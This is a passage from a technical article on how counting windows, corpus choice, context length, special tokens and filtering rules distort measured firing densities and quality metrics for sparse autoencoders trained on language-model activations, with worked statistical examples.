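| Source of the low peak | What sets its position | Effect of counting ten times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
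| Zeros replaced by a constant | The constant $\varepsilon$ | It stays in place and shrinks if some latents are merely rare |
| Latents that fired once | The resolution limit $1/N$ | It moves one unit to the left |
| Latents stuck at a low density by training | The length of training and the loss | It stays in place and becomes narrower |

Retraining is a second check. A longer run or a weaker L1 penalty may move or shrink a training artifact, but the spike from features that fired only once will still be at $1/N$.

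The shared encoder direction complicates the first test. Suppose 10,000 latents each have a density of $10^{-6}$ and the window is a million tokens. If they fire independently, about 3,680 of them will have a zero count, give or take 50. If they all fire on the same tokens, there is a 37% chance that all of them have a zero count, and otherwise none do. The expected number is the same, but a peak could appear in one sample and vanish in the next. Nanda's latents did not overlap perfectly, so the effect would be weaker, but it is still sensible to compare several separate samples.

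### The single peak of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues plotted the densities of their TopK SAEs and, unlike Bricken and colleagues, saw no second peak. They measured density over 15 million tokens, so the smallest nonzero density in their plot is $6.7 \times 10^{-8}$. The next table shows how a hidden cluster would appear in a window of that size if all of its latents had the same density and fired independently.

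| True density of the cluster | Never fire | Fire once | Fire twice | Fire three or more times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | ≈ 0% | ≈ 0% | ≈ 0% | ≈ 100% |
| $10^{-7}$ | 22% | 33% | 25% | 19% |
| $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 64% | 29% | 6% | 1% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 86% | 13% | 1% | ≈ 0% |

A large cluster at $10^{-6}$ would be obvious in the histogram. At $10^{-7}$, where the lower peak of A/16 lay, 78% of the cluster's latents would appear, although spread over several bars. The histogram is fairly good evidence that these SAEs have no large cluster of the kind Bricken and colleagues saw, but it provides little evidence about densities around $10^{-8}$. If 5% of a dictionary had that density, only 0.7% of the dictionary would show up, nearly all of it in the bar for single firings, where it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary rare latents.

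The histogram also doesn't show why the second peak is missing. AuxK, the extra loss for silent latents, tends to push latents with densities near $10^{-7}$ back into use. These SAEs also have no L1 penalty, which removes the cause Anthropic proposed, and their encoder and decoder directions match at initialization. Any of these differences could have prevented a second peak.

Density histograms for the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained without some of these measures would help distinguish between the explanations. If a TopK SAE without AuxK had a peak at low density, the L1 penalty could not be the only cause. Over a billion tokens, a latent with a density of $10^{-8}$ would fire about ten times, which is enough to tell a cluster at that density from the spike of latents that fired only once.

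### Fitting a curve to the densities

Two descriptions of the overall shape are in use: the Gaussian curve of Gao and colleagues for the logarithm of density, and Ayonrinde's Zipf curve. Gao and colleagues also measured each latent's average squared activation, an estimate of how much it matters for reconstruction, and found that its logarithm looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With latents ranked from most to least dense, the Zipf curve of Ayonrinde has the form

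$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $i$ is the rank, and for SAEs on GPT-2-sized activations $\alpha$ was about 1.0 and $\beta$ about 6.8. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.982 overall and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000.

These curves differ greatly at low densities. With $\alpha = 1$, the number of latents denser than $p$ is roughly proportional to $1/p$, so each decade (tenfold range) of density contains ten times as many latents as the decade above it. About 90% of the dictionary lies within a factor of ten of the rarest latent's density, and the histogram rises towards the left until it stops abruptly, whereas a Gaussian histogram falls off on both sides. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use an exponent of 0.5 in their synthetic benchmark. Under a pure power law with that exponent, each decade would contain a hundred times as many features as the one above it.

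Over a limited range of ranks, a log-normal distribution can look much like a power law, so a high $R^2$ doesn't show which is right. The two differ most among the rarest latents, where the measured densities drop below Ayonrinde's Zipf curve. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is among the rarest 25% and has less than 60% of the density the curve predicts for its rank, and adds a training loss to revive such latents. But a log-normal distribution would also fall below a Zipf curve at the rare end. If densities are naturally log-normal, some of the latents labelled dying are just rare.

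The label is also unreliable if it is based on too few tokens. If the curve predicts a density of $10^{-4}$, a latent with exactly that density should fire about ten times in 100,000 tokens, but it has about a 7% chance of firing fewer than six times, which would put it below the 60% line. With a million tokens, the chance of falling below the line is negligible.

Truncation at the resolution limit affects every such fit. *Equilibrium in a Reaction Network of Assemblies* (2026) describes the same limit in a model of molecular assemblies. Rank curves there break off once individual assemblies become rare, and no nonzero frequency in a snapshot can be smaller than one over the number of assemblies. For the model dictionary over a million tokens, the measured rank curve ends in two flat steps, 6,130 latents at $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and then 8,580 at $10^{-6}$, and omits the 13,490 latents with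 zero counts.

The treatment of the zeros can change a Gaussian fit even more. The following fits use the mean and standard deviation of the model dictionary's measured log densities over a million tokens:

| Treatment of zero counts | Fitted mean | Fitted standard deviation | Implied share of latents below $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | −4.76 | 0.83 | 0.3% |
| Set to $10^{-8}$ | −5.20 | 1.35 | 9% |
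| Set to $10^{-10}$ | −5.47 | 1.95 | 22% |
| *True distribution* | −5.00 | 1.00 | 2.3% |

Dropping the zeros makes very rare latents seem about seven times scarcer than they are, while replacing them makes these latents seem four to nine times more common.

It is better to fit the counts themselves. If $g(p)$ is the assumed distribution of true densities, a latent fires $c$ times with probability

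$$P(c) = \int \frac{e^{-pN}(pN)^c}{c!}\, g(p)\, dp$$

This is a Poisson mixture. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) uses the same kind of model and stresses that observed counts differ from underlying frequencies, although a heavy tail in the frequencies also produces one in the counts. The researcher fits the mean and standard deviation of $g$ to the observed counts by maximum likelihood, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero and prevents single firings from creating a false peak.

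A researcher can also fit a curve to only the latents that fired, then compare the predicted number of zeros with the observed number. If 10% of the model dictionary were truly dead, about 22,100 latents would have a zero count over a million tokens. The fitted curve would predict about 12,100, and the excess of 10,000 would match the number of dead latents. This works only if the curve keeps its shape below the resolution limit. If there were a separate cluster of latents at $10^{-8}$, almost all of them would fall in the excess and be counted as dead.

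## How the choice of text changes firing rates

A latent's density depends on the distribution of text, so a new corpus can change it even when the SAE, the activation threshold and the counting window stay the same. If a latent's subject never comes up in the sample, no method of fitting the counts can recover its density.

### Density as an average over domains

Suppose a corpus mixes several domains, such as English prose, program code and Arabic. If domain $d$ supplies a share $w_d$ of the tokens, and latent $i$ has density $p_{i,d}$ within that domain, its density on the whole corpus is

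$$p_i = \sum_d w_d\, p_{i,d}$$

The weights are shares of tokens, not of documents, so a few very long source files can count for more than many short web pages.

The table below applies the formula to three invented latents. Both corpora contain 0.13% Arabic, the share that Bricken and colleagues found in their training data. Code makes up 5% of the first corpus and 50% of the second, and English makes up the rest.

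| Latent | English | Code | Arabic | Corpus with 5% code | Corpus with 50% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 4% | 2% | 3% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Brackets | 0.1% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.50% | 4.1% |
| Arabic script | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.065% | 0.065% |

The comma latent is about eight times as dense as the bracket latent on the first corpus but less dense on the second. Counting more tokens would make these figures more precise but would not reduce the difference between the two corpora.

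The Arabic latent would fire about 650 times in a million tokens of either mixed corpus. It would never fire in ten million tokens of English, and a researcher could conclude with 95% confidence that its density is below $3 \times 10^{-7}$. This bound is correct for English but about 2,000 times too low for the mixed corpora.

The real latent that Bricken and colleagues studied is less specific, since 19% of the tokens that activate it are not Arabic. It also misses some Arabic. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character in two, the latent typically fires only on the second part, and some instances of the prefix "al-" activate a different latent instead. If it fires on half of all Arabic tokens, it would still fire about 150 times in a million tokens of English, so it would look alive there but be hard to interpret. The English rate could be lower if some of the non-Arabic tokens are punctuation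 inside Arabic passages.

For rare subjects, choosing the right text helps far more than counting more tokens. Suppose a latent fires on 1% of tokens in texts about beekeeping and nowhere else, and these texts supply one token in 100,000. Its density on the whole corpus is $10^{-7}$, so it takes a billion tokens to see about 100 firings. Ten thousand tokens about beekeeping would give about as many. A researcher who measures the firing rate in each domain separately can also calculate the density for another mixture by reweighting those rates, as long as they stay the same within each domain.

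L0 is also a weighted average over domains, because it is a sum of densities, but the alive fraction is not. If 70% of latents fire in each of three domains, the share that fires somewhere in the mixture can range from 70%, if the same latents fire in each domain, to 100%. An alive fraction measured on a narrow corpus is therefore a lower bound for any broader corpus that includes it, provided both counts cover enough tokens.

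### Why a million tokens can be a small sample

The earlier calculations treated tokens as independent trials, but tokens in the same document are not independent. A text that mentions beehives once will probably mention them again. Linguists call this tendency burstiness in words, and latents that respond to a topic show it too. A million tokens from a few long documents therefore give a less precise estimate of a rare latent's firing rate than a million tokens from many documents.

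To see how much less, suppose a sample of $N$ tokens consists of independent documents of $m$ tokens each, and that whether a latent fires on one token has a correlation of $\rho$ with whether it fires on any other token of the same document. The variance of the number of firings in one document is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$m\,p(1-p) + m(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p) = m\,p(1-p)\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

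The variance of the measured density is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect and use it when they interview whole households or villages instead of individually chosen people. Dividing $N$ by the design effect gives the number of independent tokens that would be equally informative.

For a latent tied to one topic, $\rho$ has a simple meaning. If the latent fires on a share $q$ of tokens in documents about the topic and nowhere else, two tokens from the same document both activate it with probability $pq$, so

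$$\rho = \frac{pq - p^2}{p(1-p)} \approx q$$

If a topic appears in one document in 10,000 and a latent fires on 10% of the tokens in those documents, the latent's density is $10^{-5}$ and $\rho$ is about 0.1. The table shows what a researcher can learn about this latent from a million tokens when taking one passage from each document.

| Tokens per passage | Documents | Design effect | Equivalent independent tokens | Chance of a zero count | Relative error |
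|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.005% | ±32% |
| 64 | 15,625 | 7.3 | 137,000 | 21% | ±85% |
| 1,024 | 977 | 103 | 9,700 | 91% | ±320% |
| 8,192 | 122 | 820 | 1,200 | 99% | ±910% |

The latent should fire ten times on average in every row. With passages of 1,024 tokens, most samples contain no firings, and the rare exceptions contain about a hundred. The number of documents matters much more here than the number of tokens.

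Published windows look smaller in these terms. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured firing rates over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. If each sequence came from a different document, the sample had a 37% chance of missing this topic, although ten million independent tokens would have contained about 100 firings. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used 20,000 sequences of the same length, which lowers the chance to 14%.

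The same problem affects the counters that flag dead latents during training. In a window of ten million tokens, the latent in the table has a 38% chance of never firing if the passages are 1,024 tokens long, but less than a one-in-a-million chance if they are 64 tokens long and come from different documents. Two training runs can use the same ten-million-token definition of a dead latent and flag quite different latents.

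Shuffling does not solve this. Because activations from the same document tend to be highly correlated, He and colleagues shuffle a buffer of activations to make their training batches more varied. This spreads a document's tokens over more batches but adds no new documents, so a count over the whole sample stays the same. Cutting a long document into short pieces and keeping all of them doesn't help much either, because the pieces usually share a topic.

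Dense latents are affected as well. Sun and colleagues found some that stay active over long consecutive stretches of text and seem to track the topic, such as healthcare in one part of a document and a press conference in another. If such a latent had a density of 20% and a within-document correlation of 0.5, the standard error of its measured density over 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens would be 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.1 if its activations were independent across tokens. That is accurate enough to call this latent dense, but a latent with a density near the 10% threshold could be measured as above or below it.

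Resampling whole documents instead of tokens gives realistic error bars. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) resampled its 75 evaluation articles with replacement 1,000 times and recalculated its ranking of latents by importance each time. The same procedure would work for densities if the code stored each latent's firings per document. Even adding just a count of the documents in which each latent fired would distinguish a latent that fired 100 times in one document from one that fired once in each of 100 documents.

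### Context length and position

Some latents respond to where a token stands in the text. If a latent fires with probability $p_i(j)$ at position $j$, its density over contexts of $L$ tokens is the average over positions:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} p_i(j)$$

Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens in all their experiments. They inspected the densest latents in a range of SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, and the top two were always the same. One fires increasingly often towards the end of the context and is active on about 40% of tokens. The other fires more often towards the beginning, excluding the first position, and is active on about 35%. Gao and colleagues suspect that both would fire more often without TopK.

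These percentages depend on where the context ends. In a rough model, the first latent's firing probability rises linearly from zero to 80% over 64 tokens and then stays there, while the second's falls from 70% to zero over the same distance. A third latent fires only on the first token.

| Latent | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires more often later on | 20% | 40% | 78% |
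| Fires more often early on | 53% | 35% | 2.2% |
| Fires only on the first token | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

With contexts of 1,024 tokens, the second latent would no longer count as dense. The real latents may not follow these lines beyond 64 tokens, since the SAEs weren't trained on longer contexts, but some dependence on length is unavoidable.

Position latents also appear in models with longer contexts. Sun and colleagues examined dense latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs over 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens. They projected the model's activations onto each latent's decoder direction and correlated the projections with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the beginning of the context. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs were prominent before layer 10, while others tracked position in the context throughout the model. The density of a sentence-tracking latent should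 therefore depend on sentence length, and it could differ between legal documents and chat logs, whatever their subject.

Truncation also changes firing rates because it keeps only the openings of long documents. He et al. cut each training document to 1,024 tokens. Such a sample contains many titles and introductions but few of the reference lists at the end of scientific papers, so a latent for bibliographies would fire less often on it than on complete papers.

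Longer contexts can raise L0 too. He and colleagues tested their SAEs on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each and found that L0 rose from 50 to 55, while the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct and suggest that the model represents more features there. A TopK SAE cannot activate more latents for these tokens, but He and colleagues had converted theirs to a fixed threshold, which allows L0 to grow. However, the long documents came from a different source than the training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. The 166 documents are enough for a rough estimate of L0, but a sample of that size has a 19% chance of containing no document on a topic found in 1% of documents.

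### Special tokens and the denominator

Language models often receive a special token that marks the beginning of a text, and training code adds others to mark the end or to pad short texts to a common length. Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the activation vector at the first position is generally more than ten times as long as those at other positions, except in the early layers and the last one. Later tokens direct surplus attention to the first position, so its activations differ greatly from those of ordinary text.

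Delisle and Tan found 62 latents that fire almost only on the beginning-of-text token in Llama 3.1. A latent that fires on every such token and nowhere else has a density of $1/L$, where $L$ is the context length in tokens. That is 0.8% for contexts of 128 tokens and 0.1% for 1,024. If researchers leave out special tokens, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did, the latent's density falls to zero and it is counted as dead, though it is not defective. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the width Delisle and Tan used for Llama 3.1 8B, counting all 62 as dead would lower the alive fraction by about 0.4 percentage points.

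For other latents, excluding first tokens hardly changes the density. The third densest latent that Gao and colleagues describe responds to the first position but is active on about 30% of tokens. First tokens make up only 1.6% of the tokens in 64-token contexts, so removing them would lower its density to about 29%. Most of its other activations are much weaker and occur on later tokens, and Gao and colleagues think these are interference. Its value on first tokens is usually between 14.6 and 14.8, so an activation threshold just below that range would lower its density much further, to about 1.6%.

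Reconstruction scores can be even more sensitive to the choice of text. Delisle and Tan evaluated a released SAE for Pythia-160M, with $k = 32$, on the same kind of text cut in different ways. The SAE left 2.4% of the variance unexplained over 128-token contexts, 4.0% when they excluded the first position, and 11.9% over 2,049-token contexts. The huge vectors at the first position dominate the variance and are easy to reconstruct, so a sample with more of them gives a better score. Comparing two SAEs on sparsity and reconstruction therefore requires the same context length as well as the same text.

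Researchers also have to exclude the same tokens from the numerator and denominator of a firing rate. If a quarter of the positions are padding and the code ignores firings there but still divides by all positions, every density comes out 25% too low. Delisle and Tan report a similar slip in their own code, which counted firings over 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000. This made each density 6.5% too high, so their nominal cut-off of $10^{-3}$ selected latents with firing rates above $9.39 \times 10^{-4}$. They corrected their L0 values for this. Summing the densities gives the L0, which can reveal this kind of error. With the same slip, a TopK SAE with $k = 64$ would appear to have an L0 of about 68, but it can't have more than 64 active latents per token.

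### Shifts between corpora and between models

Several groups have run the same SAE on different text or on a different version of its language model, but they mostly report L0 or loss. He et al. applied SAEs trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to the instruction-tuned version, using real chat histories, and found no significant increase in L0 except at the last layer. However, L0 measures only the average number of active latents, so it would stay the same even if half of the firings moved from latents for encyclopedia articles to latents for polite requests.

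In a similar test on Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base model to reconstruct the instruction-tuned model's activations on 1,024 of its own responses. The language model's loss rose almost as little as it did with SAEs trained on the tuned model, though the base-model SAEs compared less well on reconstruction error. The team speculates that fine-tuning mostly reweights features the base model already had and adds a few that are specific to chat. If so, the densities of individual features should shift noticeably even though the loss barely changes. Counting how often each feature fires in both models could check this.

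Lieberum and colleagues also measured the added loss on different parts of The Pile, a large collection of texts. Their SAEs added the least loss on mathematics problems and the most on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the SAEs were trained mostly on English. Poor reconstruction suggests that the dictionary has too few latents for other languages, but it does not show how often those latents fire.

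Most of these tests change the text along with the model. The 2024 paper *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* kept the text fixed, running Gemma Scope SAEs on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B over the same 409,000 tokens of web text. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's, a difference of less than 3%. Counting firings in the same run would have shown how much fine-tuning alone changes the densities.

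Corrupted text produces the clearest change in latent activity. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2 on simple, typo-free children's stories, then trained SAEs on its activations. When they put a typo in every word of a story, the number of different latents active somewhere in the text rose by nearly 30% on average. The corrupted stories had as many tokens as the clean ones, because each typo kept the word's length and the model read one character at a time.

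That 30% increase in the number of different latents that fire does not mean L0 rose by 30%. A text of 100 tokens with an L0 of 20 contains 2,000 firings, which could come from 20 different latents or from 2,000. Typos could make the text more varied from token to token without changing the average number of latents active per token. Suresh and colleagues also found more active latents when they added typos to exam questions for Llama 3.1 8B. Their increase is harder to interpret because Llama's tokenizer often splits a misspelled word into more pieces, and more latents can fire at least once in a longer sequence.

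Their method for detecting unusual text also depends directly on measured densities. It combines reconstruction error with a sum over latents:

$$\sum_i f_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the latent's activation and $p_i$ is how often it fires on the training text. A latent with a density of $10^{-5}$ gets a weight of 11.5, and one with a density of 10% gets 2.2. If a latent never fired in the reference sample, its weight is infinite, so a single activation would mark the new text as infinitely unusual. The reference count therefore needs to use enough text to avoid zeros or replace each zero with a small positive estimate.

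None of these studies seems to report how the alive fraction or the densities of individual latents change when the same SAE reads another corpus. A researcher could summarize such a change as

$$\text{turnover} = \frac{\sum_i \lvert p_i^{A} - p_i^{B} \rvert}{L_0^{A} + L_0^{B}}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two corpora. Turnover is 0 if every latent has the same density on both and 1 if no latent fires on both. Sampling noise makes it positive even for two samples of the same corpus, so the researcher would first need a baseline from splitting each corpus in half by document.

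The noise also matters for individual latents. Suppose a latent fires 30 times in a million tokens of one corpus and 12 times in a million tokens of another. If tokens were independent, the difference would be 2.8 standard errors, which most researchers would accept as real. With a design effect of 10, the difference is 0.9 standard errors, and a single extra document about the latent's topic could explain it.

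## Which quality metrics withstand changes in window, sample and threshold

The average number of active latents is much easier to measure than the firing rate of a single rare latent. Metrics that average over tokens stabilize after a modest sample, but those that depend on the rarest latents keep changing as more tokens are counted.

### L0 and reconstruction error

Let $s$ be the standard deviation, across tokens, of the number of active latents. If a sample contains $N$ tokens in passages of $m$ tokens, and the numbers for two tokens in the same passage have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of L0 is

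$$\mathrm{SE}(L_0) = s\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{N}}$$

The numerator under the root is the design effect. If latents fire independently, $s^2$ is the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over all latents, so $s$ is at most $\sqrt{L_0}$. If latents tend to fire together, $s$ is larger.

Karvonen and colleagues measure sparsity in SAEBench on 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, or 4.1 million tokens. For an SAE with an L0 of 50, $s = 25$ (more than three times the value for independent latents) and $\rho = 0.1$, the standard error is about 0.05, or 0.1% of L0. With only 100 sequences, it would be 0.8, or 1.6%. A TopK SAE normally has no sampling error in L0, because it activates exactly $k$ latents on every token.

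The L0 estimate stabilizes quickly as the sample grows because common latents contribute most of L0. In the model dictionary used earlier, the rarer half of the latents contributes only about 1%. The table below compares three statistics for that dictionary, assuming 100,000 latents that fire independently.

| Tokens counted | Standard error of L0, relative to its value of 14 | Alive fraction | Lowest nonzero density |
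|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.3% | 25% | $10^{-4}$ |
| $10^5$ | 0.08% | 58% | $10^{-5}$ |
| $10^6$ | 0.03% | 87% | $10^{-6}$ |
| $10^7$ | 0.008% | 98% | $10^{-7}$ |
| $10^8$ | 0.003% | 99.8% | $10^{-8}$ |

With 10,000 tokens, L0 is already accurate to a fraction of a percent, although three quarters of the latents have yet to fire.

Even a precise L0 estimate holds only for the kind of text and activation threshold used to measure it. He and colleagues found that L0 rose from 50 to 55 on long documents, an increase a hundred times the standard error in the SAEBench example. Raising the threshold also lowers L0, which counting more tokens won't correct.

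Reconstruction error also stabilizes quickly as the sample grows, because every token contributes to it. If the squared error has a standard deviation equal to its mean and $\rho$ is again 0.1, then 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens give a relative standard error of 0.6%. Rare latents hardly affect the result. If a latent fires once per million tokens and its failure doubles the error on those tokens, the average error rises by about one part in a million.

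A few extreme tokens can make the estimate much less stable. The main example is the enormous vectors at the first position, which made Delisle and Tan's results depend heavily on how they cut the text. The order of averaging also matters. If two tokens each have a squared error of 1 but variances of 100 and 2, dividing the total error by the total variance gives 2%, while averaging the two ratios gives 25.5%.

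The counting threshold does not affect reconstruction, because the decoder uses the latent values whether or not a researcher counts them as active. Reconstruction changes only if the researcher also sets the values below the threshold to zero.

SAEBench also measures how well the language model works when it receives the reconstruction in place of the original activations. The score, called loss recovered, is

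$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. If these losses were, for example, 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the score would be 98%. If the SAE added 50% more loss, raising $H^*$ to 2.8, the score would fall only to 97%. Because $H_0$ is so large, most SAEs score within a narrow range near 100%, so even a sampling error of half a percentage point would matter.

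### The alive fraction and the lowest densities

The alive fraction can be highly repeatable and still wrong. Every latent in the model dictionary can fire, but over a million tokens an average of 13,490 have a zero count, with a standard deviation of about 71 between samples. Repeated measurements would therefore give an alive fraction of 86.5%, give or take 0.07 percentage points, when the correct value is 100%. Lengthening the window reveals this error, but repeating the count with another seed doesn't.

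The lowest nonzero density is even less informative. If any latent has fired exactly once, this minimum equals the resolution limit $1/N$, which depends only on the number of tokens $N$. The rarest of 100,000 latents in the model dictionary has a density of around $5 \times 10^{-10}$, so the minimum would not begin to stabilize until the window reached several billion tokens.

A percentile of the densities, with zeros included, works better. The median in the model dictionary is $10^{-5}$, so a latent near the median fires about ten times in a million tokens, which is enough to measure the median well. The tenth percentile is $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and requires about ten million tokens. Over one million, it would be zero because more than a tenth of the latents would not have fired. Researchers can therefore choose the lowest percentile that their window is long enough to measure.

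The share of dense latents is much more stable than the alive fraction. If a latent has a density of 10% and its firings have a correlation of 0.5 within each sequence, the standard error of its density over SAEBench's 4.1 million tokens is 0.12 percentage points. Only latents very close to the 10% threshold could be misclassified.

Changing the text can move the alive fraction as much as changing the window. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) counted firings in Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 9B. Over ten million tokens of web text in contexts of 256 tokens, an average of 85% of latents per layer fired at least once. This alive fraction was 95% with contexts of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training. On a version of The Pile, which was closer to the training data, it was 99% even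 with the shorter contexts.

The share of silent latents fell with longer contexts, which is a little surprising. For a fixed number of tokens, longer contexts usually mean fewer documents, which should make it easier to miss rare topics. The share may have fallen because some latents respond to late positions or long-range patterns that a 256-token context can't contain.

### Which latents get an interpretability score

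Automated interpretability scoring tests whether a short description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. A language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes the description. A language model then uses the description to predict which of several new passages activate it, and the score measures how often those predictions are correct.

Dead latents have no activating passages, so this method cannot score them. A contributor said that Delphi, EleutherAI's scoring pipeline, silently excluded them, and pointed to a proposed change that would log the exclusions more clearly. The contributor also thought the number of dead latents probably affects the score.

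Rare latents can drop out too. Paulo and colleagues, who built the pipeline, show the describing model 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each and need further passages for the test. An example configuration in Delphi's documentation requires at least 200 examples per latent. If each firing supplies one example, a latent needs a density of at least $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to reach that minimum over ten million tokens.

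The Gemma Scope counts indicate how many latents such a rule would remove. In the SAEs with 131,000 latents, 30% of latents fired no more than 200 times in ten million tokens of web text, compared with 15% on The Pile. In an SAE with 16,000 latents, about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on the web text. The set of latents that qualify for scoring therefore depends on the text and the dictionary size.

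SAEBench scores 1,000 randomly selected "non-dead" latents, using two million tokens from The Pile. The number of latents this filter excludes depends on how many firings it requires. In the model dictionary, requiring one firing in two million tokens would exclude 8% of latents, and requiring 15 would exclude 44%. SAEBench's software documentation, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, directs users to a configuration file with the settings for each evaluation. Publishing that file with the score would let readers check the threshold.

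Here is an invented dictionary of 10,000 latents, in which the rare ones have less accurate descriptions:

| Group | Latents | Average score | Kept by a minimum-example rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 6,000 | 0.85 | 6,000 |
| Rare | 3,000 | 0.65 | 1,000 |
| Dead | 1,000 | none | 0 |

The average over all 9,000 live latents is 0.783. The minimum-example rule leaves 7,000 latents with an average of 0.821, so the score rises by 0.038 without any change to the SAE or its descriptions. If the researcher instead gave each dead latent a score of 0.5, the expected score for random guessing on a balanced test, the average over the whole dictionary would be 0.755.

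The size of the shift follows from a simple identity. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the filter keeps latent $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $s_i$ be the latent's score. Then

$$\text{mean score of kept latents} - \text{mean score of all latents} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)}{P(r=1)}$$

A filter raises the average score if the latents it keeps score better on average than those it removes, lowers it if they score worse, and has no effect if the two groups have the same average.

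Some metrics include dead latents. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to a known feature and average the F1 scores over all latents. A dead latent never detects its feature, so this kind of training failure should lower the average. By contrast, a score that excludes dead latents can stay high even if most of the dictionary is dead.

Filtering can also apply to the passages. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE that selects which layer of the language model to read for each input. They kept only passages in which a latent's activation exceeded a threshold, then removed latents with fewer than four such passages. Raising the threshold increased the interpretability scores but left fewer latents, so they chose 15 as a compromise.

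That increase may occur because the remaining latents are easier to describe, or because the stronger activations of any given latent are more specific. Shi and colleagues changed the set of latents and the strength of the activations at the same time. Scoring the same latents at every threshold would separate the two effects.

The mix of test passages also affects the score. For each latent, SAEBench uses ten random passages and four that activate it. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answers "inactive" gets 10 out of 14 right, or 71%. A score of 0.84 is therefore less impressive than it would be with equal numbers of active and inactive passages.

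Neither mix resembles ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues note that a typical latent is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. Suppose a description lets the judge recognise 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones. The judge would score 90% on a balanced test, but in ordinary text with one active passage per 10,000, only about one in 1,100 of its positive predictions would be correct. It would need a much lower false-alarm rate to find this latent's firings reliably.

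### Equal weights or firing rates

Most average scores give each latent equal weight, whether it fires on a third of all tokens or once per million. The Delphi contributor was interested in weighting scores by firing rate, because an SAE could otherwise hide many mixed concepts in a small number of latents. The weighted score is

$$S_w = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{1}{L_0}\sum_i p_i s_i$$

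Weighting each latent's score by how often it fires gives the expected score of the latent behind a randomly chosen firing, whereas weighting all latents equally gives the expected score of a randomly chosen latent.

Suppose 50 latents each fire on 20% of tokens and score 0.6, while another 100,000 latents together contribute 40 to L0 and score 0.85. Weighting all latents equally gives an average of 0.85, because the 50 dense latents are a tiny part of the dictionary, but weighting by firings gives 0.80, because those 50 account for a fifth of all firings.

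Weighting by firing rate also makes the score less sensitive to the window. If the common latents in the invented dictionary above fire once per thousand tokens and the rare ones once per million, the weighted score is 0.85 with or without the minimum-example rule. But it would be 0.85 even if every rare latent were meaningless, so it is a poor choice for a researcher looking for rare concepts. The weights still depend on the text and the activation threshold.

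Sampling can make an average weighted by firing rate unreliable. Half of all firings in the model dictionary come from about 1% of its latents, so a random sample of 1,000 latents would contain about ten from that group, and those ten would carry about half the weight in the score. Researchers can avoid this by choosing latents with probability proportional to their firing rates and then taking a plain average.

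The choice of weights would matter little if density and interpretability were unrelated. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* reports no observed correlation between density and detection F1. The study scored 16,299 of its SAE's 16,384 latents (99.5%). Even if the other 85 had all scored zero, the average would have fallen by only half a percent, so exclusions cannot explain the result.

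But the result may not carry over to sparser dictionaries, because the radiology SAE activates an average of 256 latents per token, a mean density of 1.6%. The study's 500,000 samples were also too few to examine latents with densities far below $10^{-6}$. Its descriptions were based on the strongest tenth of each latent's activations, and its test examples came from the strongest fifth, so a common latent with many vague weak activations could still score well. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, by contrast, found that very frequent latents tended to be less interpretable.

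Density did matter for steering. The radiology researchers added a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations and checked whether the intended concept changed in the report the model wrote. Among 50 highly interpretable latents, those that fired more often tended to have stronger intended effects, with a rank correlation of 0.40. A dictionary's average steering score could therefore depend on how many rare latents the researchers tested, even if its interpretability score did not.

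### The 2026 audit of SAEBench

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench, which he had helped develop. He evaluated the same SAE with different random seeds, followed other SAEs through training, and compared scores with known answers on synthetic data.

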